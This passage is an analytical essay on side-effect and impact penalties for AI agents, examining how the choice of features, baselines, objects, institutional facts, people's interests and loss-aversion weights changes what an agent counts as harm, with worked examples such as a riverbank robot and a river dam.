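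How finely the cells divide the world affects R more than is obvious from the formula. Suppose that without the AI the future would fall into one of 1,000 equally likely cells, and that with the AI it will fall into one of 1,000 entirely different cells, also equally likely. The two sets of cells don't overlap, yet no cell's probability differs by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001. The formula detects an AI that steers the world into one particular cell, but it can miss sweeping, unpredictable changes, especially when there are many cells.

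Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum. One such version is half the sum of all the differences, which correctly gives 1 in this case. But it also equals 1 whenever one can tell for certain from the variables that the AI is on, even if the AI has done nothing else. So a designer who uses it can't make the description as fine as possible either.

The probabilities in R also limit the penalty to changes that the agent can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, and she wins by that one vote. They don't want to count the breakfast as high-impact, since many other trifles could have swung such a close election. If the AI couldn't have predicted the effect, the probability of Alice winning is the same whether the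 AI is on or off, so the penalty is zero.

Naiff and Goel apply the same restriction to the effects of lifting a finger. The movement can change the weather, which may delay a conception by a few seconds and cause a different child to be born. They hold that people who talk about side effects usually mean effects that somebody could at least roughly predict.

Chaos leaves many of the statistics that people care about intact. Hammett remarks that butterflies flapping their wings can't make it snow in New York City in July. They can change which days it rains, or make it rain six times that month instead of seven. An agent whose features describe the climate can therefore treat its effect on next month's weather as no change, and still count a plan that would dry out the whole region as a change.

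### A baseline made of many states

If the world without the agent could turn out in many ways, it seems arbitrary to pick one as the baseline. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) used a distribution of outcomes instead. SafeLife was an early test world for side effects, built on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in its grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and may wreck others on the way. Some levels contain "spawners", which create live cells at random, so two runs without the agent end up in different states.

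The side-effect score compares two long records:

1. After the agent has finished at time t, the program returns to the starting state and runs the world for t steps without the agent.
2. It continues this run and samples 1,000 states. For each square of the grid, it calculates how often each type of cell occupies that square.
3. It does the same for 1,000 states that follow the end of the agent's own run.
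4. It then calculates the *earth-mover distance* between the two maps of frequencies, as if they were piles of soil and a worker had to turn one into the other at the lowest cost. Moving one unit by k squares costs tanh(k/5), which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Adding or removing a unit costs 1.

A small displacement therefore counts as a small change, and moving something very far counts as almost as large a change as destroying it. The method assumes that one long run visits states about as often as many separate runs would. Sampling also leaves some noise. With random patterns on the board, two runs without an agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so 100,000 samples would reduce it to about 1%.

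Averaging over time hides some changes. Disturbing a random patch that soon grows back hardly changes the frequencies, and delaying a regularly blinking pattern by one step doesn't change them at all. Ignoring the delay is sensible if the pattern stands alone, but the map averages each square separately, so it doesn't show which squares are alive at the same time. Two traffic lights at a crossing that are each green half the time have the same averages whether they take turns or turn green together, even though cars collide when both are green.

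### Does ignorance lower an agent's impact?

Limiting the penalty to foreseeable changes seems to confuse the world with what the agent knows about it. A robot that pours poison into a river can do harm even if it has no idea who will drink the water.

The poison is the easier part of the objection to answer. Suppose one person in a town of 10,000 will fall ill, and the robot can't tell who. For each resident, the probability of falling ill rises by only 0.0001. But if the designer's list also includes a coarser feature, the number of people who fall ill, the robot foresees a large change, because the probability that this number is zero drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

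An agent's ignorance can still lower its penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the AI has trouble predicting a variable, its probabilities with and without X will be closer together. They consider this an advantage because it helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But two AIs could then serve the same voter the same breakfast and get different penalties because one understands voters better. An agent that decides what to investigate would therefore have a reason to avoid learning more.

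A different measure in their paper partly fixes this. The AI has to estimate how well an ideal reasoner, with unlimited computing power, could tell from the state of the world in, say, 50 years whether the AI had been on. Given all the data, such a reasoner could probably always tell, and every act would count as detectable again. So the AI instead estimates how large a random sample of the data the reasoner would need before the evidence favoured one answer by a factor of more than 10. An AI that has remade the world leaves traces in almost any sample, while a discreet one leaves few. Under this measure, the AI can no longer excuse an effect simply because it didn't know about it. But it still has to guess what a better reasoner would conclude, and may guess badly if it is poorly informed.

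Another reply applies to molecules. Steane and Givental both treat quantum events as genuinely random and argue that collisions amplify this randomness almost immediately. If they are right, there is no fact about where each molecule would have been a second later if the robot had stood still, so nobody could use more than a distribution as a baseline, however much they knew. That is a good reason to ignore the exact paths of air molecules, but it doesn't excuse an agent for failing to find out who drinks from the river when it could easily have done so.

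### What an object is

Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables doesn't include vases or boundary stones. People mostly describe their surroundings in terms of objects, and such descriptions also leave out most of the physical detail. Givental describes his desk first as a rigid body, then as a continuous material that carries sound, and finally as a lattice of atoms. If he knocks on the desk without moving it, nothing changes in the first description, because a rigid body has only a shape, a position and an orientation. In the second, waves travel through the wood, and in the third, countless atoms shift.

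Describing the world as objects requires rules that a list of particle positions doesn't contain. These rules determine whether a thing is the same one that was here yesterday, what kind of thing it is, and whether it is intact or broken. They are harder to state than they look, but they let an agent ignore the grains that rain washes off a boundary stone and still notice when the stone splits.

Whether an object has been preserved depends on the rule for its identity over time. Suppose a robot replaces one plank of a 20-plank footbridge each month. Most people would say it is still the same bridge after 20 months, though none of the original planks are left. A designer who wants to protect original material might instead count two bridges as the same only if they share at least 90% of their planks. With a stepwise baseline, the bridge always counts as the same, because each replacement leaves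 95% of the planks in place. With the starting state as the baseline, it stops counting as the same bridge in the third month, when only 85% of the original planks remain.

Philosophers call this the puzzle of the ship of Theseus. In Thomas Hobbes's version, applied to the bridge, somebody keeps the old planks and rebuilds the bridge from them in a yard. The bridge hasn't moved if it is the thing that has continuously spanned the stream, but it is now in the yard if it is the thing made of those planks. A robot told to leave the bridge in place needs to know which definition applies.

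### Permitted changes of kind

A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by tracking only what kind of thing each object is. *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), by the pseudonymous researcher TurnTrout, proposed such a method, called *whitelisting*. It was partly a response to penalties on particle displacement. TurnTrout criticized these penalties because random effects throughout the universe would dominate them and because they treat mending a vase like breaking one.

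A whitelisting agent divides its surroundings into objects and assigns each one probabilities of being different kinds of thing, such as a vase, a chair or a heap of shards. It learns from examples which changes from one kind to another are acceptable, and these form its whitelist. It is penalized for any other change in proportion to how much probability has moved. If the agent was 95% sure that an object was a vase and is now 95% sure that it is shards, 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards". Each entry in the whitelist applies in one direction, so the agent may be allowed to turn shards into a vase but not a vase into shards. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, with reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist reached its goals without side effects, while a similar agent without a whitelist broke more than 80 vases.

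These small worlds had a clear list of objects, and the penalty depends heavily on that list. TurnTrout gives the example of a tiled floor. If the floor is one object, tearing it up turns a floor into a pile of tiles, which may be forbidden under that list. If each tile is an object, every tile is still a tile afterwards and the agent incurs no penalty. The agent also incurs no penalty for passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, since the drive is still a hard drive after its data are gone. For the same reason, it could replace an heirloom vase with another vase without penalty.

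Kinds can also be too broad. If an agent learns from a cooking video that whole eggs may become broken eggs, it also has permission to break the eggs in a nest. The designer can treat eggs in kitchens and eggs in nests as separate kinds, but only after thinking of the nest. Whitelisting was supposed to reduce the number of cases designers have to anticipate.

### One heap or 50,000 pebbles

TurnTrout assumed that an agent need not identify objects at several levels at once, such as a forest, a tree in it and the bark on that tree. The designer then has to choose a level. If an average pebble weighs 40 grams, two tonnes of gravel are either one heap or 50,000 pebbles. Suppose the agent counts each moved object as a loss of 1 and multiplies losses by λ = 2. The penalty for shifting the gravel is 2 if it is one heap and 100,000 if it is 50,000 pebbles. The penalty for moving the boundary stone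 is 2 in either case. Repairs A and B are therefore equally disruptive under the first description, but A is 50,000 times as disruptive as B under the second.

There is also no particular pebble that makes the difference between a heap and a few scattered stones. If the designer defines a heap as at least 1,000 pebbles, the robot can take 49,000 pebbles from a heap of 50,000 and still leave a heap, but taking one more counts as destroying it.

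Counting what gets destroyed instead of what moves gives different rankings again:

| Act | Atoms moved | Pebbles broken | Heaps lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole heap to another spot (A) | about 6 × 10^28 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread the heap evenly over the bank | about 6 × 10^28 | 0 | 1 |
| Crush one pebble | about 10^24 | 1 | 0 |

Measured in atoms, crushing one pebble is by far the smallest change, but it is the only loss if the objects are pebbles. If the objects are heaps, the only loss is from spreading the gravel. A gardener who had just built the heap would probably prefer the last column, while a geologist who had labelled the crushed pebble would prefer the column before it.

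Replacing particles with large objects isn't enough if the designer still measures change by how much matter is displaced. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that after a billion years the planets have drifted far from the orbits they would otherwise have had. All living people together weigh around 5 × 10^11 kilograms, and the Earth weighs about 6 × 10^24 kilograms. Killing everyone would therefore displace a trivial amount of mass compared with the drift. An agent that counted living people would rank the killing as the larger change.

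On the riverbank, a whitelist of kinds penalizes none of the three repairs, whereas the particle count, once it included the air, penalized all three alike. The gravel is still gravel, the boundary stone is still a stone and the land register is still a register. The list has no entry for who owns the land, so the robot could sign one owner's plot over to the other without penalty.

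## The status quo in institutions and in people's interests

An entry in a land register can determine who may build on a riverbank, sell it or keep others off it. Ownership doesn't appear in a list of particles or physical objects because it depends on how people treat the land.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known account of institutional facts. *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003), an exchange named after Searle's 1995 book, starts from his distinction between *brute facts*, such as the existence of the Earth, which hold whether or not there are any human institutions, and *institutional facts*, such as the existence of Utah, which depend on them. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle explains institutional facts by what he calls status functions. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note buys lunch only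 because people collectively accept that it has the status of money. Rules that assign such a status usually take the form "X counts as Y in context C".

People can apply the rule to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract counts as getting married. Some institutional facts don't need a physical X. Most money is only an entry in a bank's records, and according to Searle, the amount you have changes only in that the record changes.

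### The stone and the register

The riverbank robot could move the boundary stone (B) or alter a line in the land register (C). Which act moves the boundary depends on what people treat as determining where it runs.

Searle imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall decays until only a line of stones is left, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat the stones as the boundary, so moving a stone could well move the boundary. Barry Smith replies with the border of Colorado, a mathematical line that corresponds to nothing on the ground. Moving a signpost would therefore not move the border. Smith compares the map that records the border to a bank's record of transactions.

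Suppose the boundary between the two owners runs straight from the robot's stone to another stone 50 metres away. Moving the robot's stone two metres sideways would shift the line, leaving a triangle of 50 square metres between its old and new positions. Suppose also that the robot's new entry in the register records that triangle as the neighbour's.

| Act | If courts go by the stone | If courts go by the register |
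|---|---|---|
| Move the stone (B) | 50 m² changes hands, and the register is now wrong | Nobody gains or loses land, but the stone is misleading |
| Alter the register (C) | Nobody gains or loses land, but the register is wrong | 50 m² changes hands, and the stone is now misleading |

No measurement of the rock or the ink could tell the robot which column applies.

It may also be that neither act transfers any land, because the owners never agreed to it. Smith makes this point against Searle with the case of a murderer who buries a homeowner in her cellar and alters the registration documents. Everybody takes him for the owner, so he counts as the owner, but he isn't. Similarly, people treated the Berlin Wall as the border in almost all contexts, though the official border lay some metres away. Searle answers that anyone who calls the official line the "real" border is applying preferred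 criteria for what counts as a border, so being the border still depends on what counts as one.

A designer can accept both points, but then needs at least three features: who owns the land by the preferred criteria, whom the register names, and whom people believe to be the owner. An agent that tracks only one of these can change the other two without penalty. The preferred criteria may also give no clear answer. In an account of German reunification that Smith quotes, East German officials had blacked out or removed old titles, and up to twelve people later claimed the same property on the island of Rügen. A robot told to leave ownership on Rügen unchanged would first have had to decide who owned what.

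### Becoming a widow

It would be simpler to return to the proposal to count only intrinsic properties, which excluded Fodor's fridgeons. The philosopher Peter Geach gave an argument for it in 1969. Under what Francescotti (1999), in *Mere Cambridge Properties*, calls the Cambridge criterion, a thing changes whenever it gains or loses a property. Geach objected that Socrates would then change by becoming shorter than Theaetetus, even if only Theaetetus had grown.

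Xanthippe becomes a widow when her husband Socrates dies, though his death doesn't in itself alter her. Geach called this kind of change a "mere Cambridge change". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) reports something of a consensus that a thing undergoes real change only if its intrinsic properties change. A designer might conclude that an agent should ignore all other changes.

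One test for an intrinsic property is that any perfect duplicate of the thing must have it too. A perfect duplicate of a twenty-euro note made in a garage is a forgery, a duplicate of a boundary stone in another field marks no boundary, and a duplicate of Xanthippe, Socrates' wife, has never been married. Being genuine money, marking a boundary and being married are therefore extrinsic properties, and an agent that ignores extrinsic properties ignores ownership, marriage and debt along with the fridgeons. It would still count killing Socrates as a change, because death alters his body, but it could annul every marriage in Athens and be penalized only for physical changes such as the ink on the documents.

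The ban also excludes position, so moving the boundary stone would not count as changing it. A designer can fix this by admitting intrinsic *relations*, which hold between things purely because of how those things are and how they are related to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives being one metre apart as a possible example. Marriage is still excluded, because whether two people are married also depends on officials, laws and what everybody else accepts.

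Treating the whole city as the object puts its laws, its records and its inhabitants' attitudes inside it, so who is married to whom could be intrinsic to the city. But if Fodor's fridge is in the city, the number of fridgeons there is also intrinsic to it, so the rule admits fridgeons along with marriages.

In *Cambridge changes revisited*, Weberman rejects Geach's view and argues that some relational changes are genuine. His argument concerns things we identify by properties that don't reduce to physical ones, and his examples include social phenomena. This seems more sensible than a ban on relational properties, under which becoming a widow wouldn't count as a change. But the designer must then choose which relational properties matter, and the ban was attractive because it seemed to make that choice unnecessary.

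### Law as the baseline

Once ownership is a feature, the baseline has to specify who owns what. American lawyers have long argued about whether the obvious choice, current ownership, is neutral.

In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. In "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the Court's main error in this period was its choice of baseline. According to Bernstein's summary of the argument in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), the judges treated the market order under the common law as part of nature, when it was a legal construct, and measured state action against it. A law that redistributed wealth therefore looked like interference, while enforcing existing property rights looked like leaving people alone. Sunstein concedes in *Reply* (2003) that his article "was not a work of legal history",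 but the point about baselines holds even if he was wrong about what the judges were thinking.

Suppose the law has left one person with 300 euros and another with 100. An agent that uses the λ formula with λ = 2 can either do nothing or transfer 100 euros from the first person to the second.

| Baseline | Leave 300 and 100 | Transfer, giving 200 and 200 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 0 | −200 + 100 = −100 | Leave |
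| Equal shares | 100 − 200 = −100 | 0 | Transfer |

If the law had instead given each person 200 euros, an agent that takes present holdings as its baseline would refuse to move 100 euros in the other direction. Such an agent protects whatever distribution it finds, even one that a legislature created the day before.

Sunstein developed the argument in *The Partial Constitution* (1993). Bennett writes in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes* (1994), a review of that book, that Sunstein rejects "status quo neutrality", the view that respecting existing holdings signals neutrality and departing from them signals partisanship. On Bennett's reading, Sunstein thinks the status quo may stand only if there are independent reasons for it.

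People plan around what they have, which is at least one good reason to protect existing holdings. Somebody who buys a house because the register names the seller as its owner may borrow money and change jobs to live there. If a court later reverses the entry, the buyer may lose far more than a new owner would gain, and it's no comfort that the law created the title. In a passage that Bennett quotes, Sunstein defends private property on similar grounds, writing that protecting existing holdings encourages planning and investment and gives citizens a degree of independence from the state. Bennett finds this hard to reconcile with Sunstein's disdain for the status quo. He also warns that if the government had to reconsider all existing rules with each new proposal, the expectations that property was meant to protect would at best be constantly unstable.

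The reply justifies some extra weight on losses, but only where people rely on what they have. If a clerk assigned a strip of land to the wrong owner last week and neither neighbour has heard of it, the reply gives little reason to put extra weight on the loss of that strip. There is more reason to do so when a tenant would lose a field she has farmed for 30 years on yearly leases, even if she has no legal right to another lease. Expectations and legal titles overlap only partly, so a designer who finds the reply convincing should probably track people's interests as well as the register.

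### Welfare, options and entitlements

The philosopher Joel Feinberg analysed harm in terms of interests in *Harm to Others* (1984). A person has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose depending on how it fares. He held that harming her, in the sense that matters for the criminal law, means setting back one of her interests in a way that wrongs her.

An *interest baseline* compares each person's situation after an act with her situation in the baseline state. A designer can measure that situation in at least three ways:

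- *Welfare* is how well her life is going.
- *Options* are the goals she could achieve if she tried.
- *Entitlements* are the things she has a right to, whether or not she uses them.

These can conflict completely. Suppose the robot has to get a digger to the riverbank, past the home of a woman called Vera, and has three possible routes.

On the first, it crosses a corner of Vera's meadow at night without asking. The ground is frozen, the digger leaves no trace and she never finds out. On the second, it destroys a footpath across a neighbour's land, which the neighbour had kept open as a favour. The path was Vera's only way to reach a chapel on the hill, but she has never wanted to go there and never will. On the third, it drives up and down the public road outside her house for an afternoon. The noise is within the legal limit and she does everything she had planned, but with a headache.

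| Route | Vera's welfare | Vera's options | Vera's entitlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | same | same | infringed |
| Footpath | same | fewer | same |
| Road | lower | same | same |

Each measure counts only one route as a loss, and it's a different route each time. If the agent combined all three measures and weighted the losses equally, the routes would tie. The designer also has to decide how finely to list options, because a quiet afternoon could count as an option, and then the road would take an option from Vera too.

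Feinberg's definition doesn't settle the matter by itself either. The noise on the road isn't a harm in his sense if it wrongs nobody. The night crossing wrongs Vera, but it harms her only if she has an interest in controlling who enters her meadow, not just in the state of the grass.

The difference between institutions and interests grows when an institution survives in form but stops doing anything for people. Suppose 40 households along the river hold fishing licences, which are listed in a public register, and an association meets every spring to set the season's dates. An agent in charge of a dam upstream diverts so much water that all the fish die. The licences remain valid, the register is still accurate, and the association still meets. If the agent's features are the licences, the register and the association, it has changed nothing by that measure. It would have incurred a larger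 penalty for cancelling one licence that its holder hadn't used for ten years.

The households have clearly lost both welfare and options, since they can no longer catch their supper. It is less clear whether they have lost anything they were entitled to. If a licence grants the right to cast a line, all 40 households still have that right. If it grants a share in a living fishery, all 40 have lost their share. A court might take years to decide which reading is correct, but the agent has to choose one before it opens the sluice.

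### What others can still do

Options are easier to put into a program than welfare, because a program can check whether a goal is reachable without a measure of how much anyone would enjoy it. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) builds options into planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. In the paper's main setting, a state is a list of the features that are true.

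Their first definition follows the pattern of the earlier penalties. A side effect is any feature that the plan changes without the goal requiring it. The program can then look for a plan with the fewest side effects. This count alone doesn't distinguish bad changes from harmless ones.

Their second definition concerns the other agents who will act in the same place afterwards. A plan has a *goal side effect* on an agent if that agent could have achieved some goal from the starting state but can no longer achieve it once the plan is complete. The designer lists goals G that an agent i might have, gives each pair a weight w(G, i), and scores the plan by

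score = sum of w(G, i) over every listed pair where i could reach G before the plan but not after it.

The weight can express how likely i is to act next and want G, or how important it is to leave i free to choose G. Lower scores are better. The formula counts only losses, so a plan that closes off one goal gets no credit for making ten others possible.

Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck that crosses a grid to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals, so the score is 3 when each goal has a weight of 1. The truck can also clean as many as three squares. If it uses this ability to leave the beaver a path to the tree and the raccoon a path to the fountain,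 the score falls to 1.

However, the raccoon has to take a different path from the one it would have chosen. Klassen and colleagues count this separately as a *policy side effect*, which occurs when a particular way of reaching a goal stops working, whether or not another way remains. The better plan has two such side effects. Any plan that puts a goal out of reach also ruins every policy for reaching it.

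Klassen and colleagues compared the definitions on 12 small test problems. In the truck problem, an ordinary planner changed 17 features and blocked all three goals. A planner that minimized changed features changed 13 and still blocked all three, while one that minimized goal side effects blocked only one. In a problem based on painting floor tiles, minimizing changed features cut their number from 6 to 2 but raised the number of other agents' goals that were blocked from 0 to 1. They caution that such numbers depend heavily on the details of each problem, but the floor tile problem shows that an agent can change fewer features and still leave other agents less able to pursue their goals. Protecting goals also took more computing, with planning time for the truck problem rising from half a second to 38 seconds.

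Earlier methods, including penalties on changes in attainable utility, mostly considered what the agent itself could still do. Klassen and colleagues object that if a tall robot puts something on a high shelf, the robot can still reach it but anyone shorter can't.

Counting goals doesn't remove the need to choose features, because the program describes goals in terms of states. If it has no feature for whether a vase is broken, it can't represent the goal of having an intact vase. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn that a robot might protect the goals on its list by disrupting goals that nobody thought to include.

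The method can, however, explain why institutional facts matter. Searle holds that all of them exist to create power, such as an owner's power to sell her land. If a planner includes selling and building among people's possible actions, altering the register can prevent the owner from achieving the goal "sell the strip by the river", so the designer doesn't need a separate penalty for changes in ownership. But the planner still has to represent ownership to work out who can sell.

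### What people know

Somebody can also lose the use of a thing because she no longer knows where it is. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) considers changes in what people know or believe that are not part of an agent's stated objective. It requires knowledge to be true, so people can lose knowledge when the world changes and their beliefs don't. For example, if you know there is a chocolate cake in the fridge and somebody eats it without telling you, you still believe the cake is there, but you no longer know it. By Geach's standard, this loss of knowledge is a mere Cambridge change in you, like Xanthippe's widowhood, and an agent that counted only people's intrinsic properties would miss it.

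The idea was tested in a simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and leaves. Then a human who hasn't watched the robot comes in and can't see into closed cupboards. Whoever performs an action loses one point. The human believes that everything is where it used to be.

A robot that considers only its own task puts everything into one cupboard, because that is faster. A human who wants the dishes looks in the wrong place first and loses seven points. If she checks only one cupboard, she never finishes her task. Another robot takes her losses into account but assumes that she can see everything. It puts everything where she could fetch it in the fewest steps, and she loses a point when she looks for the utensils in their old place. A third robot, which allows for her limited view, loses four points by putting each item back where it came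 from, but she loses none.

By the goal-based definition, neither of the first two robots has a side effect on her. The dishes are still within reach, and some sequence of her actions would get them, though she doesn't know which one. The policy-based definition can detect the problem if the designer lists her routine of looking in the usual cupboard and stopping there.

When the third robot finishes, it adds to its own reward a multiple of the reward the human can expect from then on, given what she has observed. This also gives it a reason to improve her situation. For a designer who wants the robot only to avoid making things worse, Klassen and colleagues suggest capping the human's expected reward at its value in the starting state. The robot then loses reward if it leaves her worse off than she was at the start, but gains nothing if it leaves her better off.

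The method responds to false beliefs only when they harm the human, and it can discourage true ones. In another test, a cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the human learns that there is food inside, eats it and gets sick, so the robot closes the door. A designer who thinks false beliefs are bad in themselves would have to represent beliefs explicitly and check them against the world.

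Simply penalizing changes in belief would be a mistake because, as Klassen and colleagues remark, it may be undesirable to keep somebody's beliefs stable while the world changes. Suppose courts go by the land register and the robot has altered the entry for the strip by the river. The previous owner still believes the strip is his and is about to build a shed on it. A robot that avoids changing beliefs would let him build rather than correct his belief.

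## How merging or splitting features changes what counts as a loss

Two designers can agree on the baseline, which things matter and what each is worth, and still build agents that make opposite choices. Suppose the agent in charge of the dam can open a gate that sends more water down the river's eastern arm. One household on that arm would catch 3 more fish a day, one household on the western arm would catch 2 fewer, and no one else would be affected. A fish is worth the same to both households, and the baseline is their catch with the gate shut.

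One designer gives the agent a feature for each household's catch. The other gives it a single feature, the village's total catch.

| Features | Score of opening the gate, λ = 2 | Score of opening the gate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each household's catch | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| The village's total catch | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the gate shut scores 0, so with λ = 2 the first agent keeps it shut and the second opens it. With λ = 1, both agents open it.

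The total is a coarse-graining of the household figures because it treats every division of the same number of fish among the households as the same state. Both designers use ordinary features measured in the same unit, so their disagreement doesn't come from a contrived predicate or mismatched units. They disagree only about whether one household's gain may cancel another's loss before the agent multiplies by λ.

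### How much a merger adds

Let one feature gain a and another lose b, where both numbers are positive. If the agent scores the features separately, the act scores a − λb. If the agent merges them, the single feature changes by a − b, and there are two cases:

- If a is at least b, the merged score is a − b, which is higher than a − λb by (λ − 1)b.
- If a is less than b, the merged score is λ(a − b), which is higher than a − λb by (λ − 1)a.

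So in either case

merged score − separate score = (λ − 1) · min(a, b).

When one feature gains and the other loses, merging them cancels the loss up to the size of the gain, and each cancelled unit raises the agent's score by λ − 1. If both features gain or both lose, nothing cancels and merging them doesn't change the score.

The same reasoning works for any number of features. If the gains sum to G and the losses sum to L, merging all the features into one total raises the score by (λ − 1) · min(G, L). Suppose 39 households each gain 1 fish and the fortieth loses 20. An agent with λ = 2 scores the act at 39 − 40 = −1 if it counts each household's fish separately, and at 39 − 20 = 19 if it counts only the village's total.

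Merging therefore never lowers an act's score, and splitting never raises it. If doing nothing scores 0, merging can make the agent more permissive but never stricter, and splitting can only do the reverse. This may not hold if the baseline is the starting state and the world is changing by itself, because merging can then raise the score of doing nothing too. For example, suppose that without the agent one household will gain 5 and another will lose 4, while if the agent intervenes the first will stay as it is and the second will lose only 1. Scored by household, doing nothing gets 5 − (2 × 4) = −3 and intervening gets −2, so the agent intervenes. Scored by village total, doing nothing gets 1 and intervening still gets −2, so the agent does nothing.

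The formula also implies that the two designers can disagree about whether an act scores above 0 only when G lies between L and λL. For λ = 2, this means the gains are worth between one and two times the losses. An act with G below L scores below 0 under both descriptions, and an act with G above λL scores above 0 under both.

Often neither description merges the features of the other, although everything above assumes that one does. For example, a designer could list each household's catch or the village's catch of each kind of fish, which divide the same fish differently. If two households each gain 2 trout and lose 2 perch, and the fish are equally valuable, the household list records no change, while the list of kinds records a gain of 4 and a loss of 4, which scores −4 with λ = 2. If one household instead gains 2 of each kind and the other loses 2 of each, the list of kinds records no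 change and the household list gives −4.

Perhaps some other way of valuing changes would escape the problem. Let v be any rule that assigns a value to each change in a feature. No merger matters if and only if

v(x) + v(y) = v(x + y) for every x and y.

Setting x and y to zero gives v(0) = 0. Setting y to −x then gives v(−x) = −v(x), so a loss must count as much as an equal gain. Splitting a change into n equal parts gives v(x) = n · v(x/n), so each part has 1/n of the value. If a larger gain never counts for less than a smaller one, v(x) must equal cx for some constant c. The λ formula has this form only when λ = 1.

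Some versions of loss aversion use curves instead of straight lines. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) describes one in which a gain of x counts as x to the power α, where α is at most 1. With α = ½, two separate gains of 4 count as 2 + 2 = 4, while a merged gain of 8 counts as about 2.8. Merging lowers the score in this case, so a designer who uses such a curve can't assume that merging features will always move the score in the same direction.

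### How people bundle their own gains and losses

Economists had to choose how finely to measure losses when they extended loss aversion from money to goods in general. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) measured them attribute by attribute. In O'Donoghue and Sprenger's formulation, each good n has its own reference level and its own loss-aversion coefficient λ_n, and the person adds up the results. *Reference Dependence Loss Aversion and Brand Choice* applies this approach to scanner data on purchases and reports significant loss aversion and better forecasts than a standard model.

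The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Prospect Theory*, illustrates the effect with twins who have identical tastes. Andy takes a job with a $10,000 raise, Bobbie takes one with an extra day of holiday each month, and both consider the two jobs equally good. The company then offers each of them $500 to swap. Suppose losses count double (λ = 2) and the 12 days are worth $10,000 to each. By swapping, Andy would lose $9,500 in money and gain $10,000 worth of holiday, for a score of 10,000 − 19,000 = −9,000. Bobbie's score would be 10,500 − 20,000 = −9,500, so both refuse. If each had a single feature for the overall value of the job, they would both score 500 and swap.

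Scoring similar goods separately can give absurd results. Koszegi and Rabin (2004), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, imagine someone who can barely tell two brands of orange juice apart. She expected six ounces of one and is offered eight ounces of the other instead. With a feature for each brand and λ = 2, the exchange scores 8 − 12 = −4, and she turns down the extra juice. With one feature for orange juice, it scores 8 − 6 = 2. Koszegi and Rabin conclude that people count gains and losses in kinds of experience, which may not match the list of goods. For example, swapping orange juice for grapefruit juice involves three features: orange taste, grapefruit taste and thirst relief. They note that this redescription makes no difference to standard consumer theory, where only the net value matters, as one would expect for λ = 1.

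They also propose a test for whether somebody keeps two features separate:

1. Find two options that she values equally and that differ only in those features, such as a film with better acting and a film with better music.
2. Promise her one of them.
3. Offer to exchange it for the other, with a little money added.

If she refuses the exchange, she counts the two features separately, and if she accepts, she treats them as one. This is because, under the merging formula, an exchange between options that differ by a in each feature scores −(λ − 1)a plus the money when she keeps the features separate, and only the money when she merges them.

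Koszegi and Rabin would also rule out some splits. They hold that nobody counts gains and losses in left shoes and right shoes separately, because a left shoe is worth little without the right one. But they admit that choosing the features requires psychological assumptions from outside their model. They also suspect that experience can change which features apply. For example, someone who has long spent Friday nights either playing basketball or going out may stop feeling a loss over whichever one she misses.

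*On the role of similarity in mental accounting and hedonic editing* (2021) proposes that people put outcomes that share salient attributes into one mental account and dissimilar outcomes into different accounts. Six studies supported predictions about timing based on this rule. For instance, people preferred similar losses close together and dissimilar losses further apart.

A designer can learn from this work how one person bundles her own experiences, which is useful for an agent that serves only that person. According to the textbook, though, a theory that predicts human choices well isn't necessarily the best one for an artificial agent. The work helps much less with the gate, because the test requires one chooser who would receive both the gain and the loss, and nobody does when one household gets the fish and another goes without.

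### Resetting the baseline between steps

The same effect occurs with one household at two times instead of two households. The agent shuts off the eastern arm for repairs, which lowers the household's daily catch by 2, and later reopens it with a better flow, which raises the catch by 3. If the agent compares the final catch with the initial catch, the plan scores 1. If it resets the baseline after the first stage and adds the two stages' scores, the plan scores −4 + 3 = −1, and the agent never begins the repairs. The difference is again (λ − 1) · min(a, b), with stages in place of households. The stepwise baseline resets this way in a world where nothing else changes.

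The effect grows with repetition. When losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2), an agent that raises and lowers a feature by 1 a hundred times scores −100 if it resets the baseline after each movement, and 0 if it compares only the beginning with the end. An agent that resets too often could refuse to operate a drawbridge, because it would count a net loss each time it raised and lowered the bridge.

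Nobody can lead an agent that resets its baseline, one acceptable step at a time, to a result that it would have rejected at the outset. Because splitting never raises a score, a series of steps that each score at least 0 also scores at least 0 against the original baseline. The footbridge did lose all its planks this way, because its designer used a threshold of 90% instead of a loss proportional to the number of planks removed.

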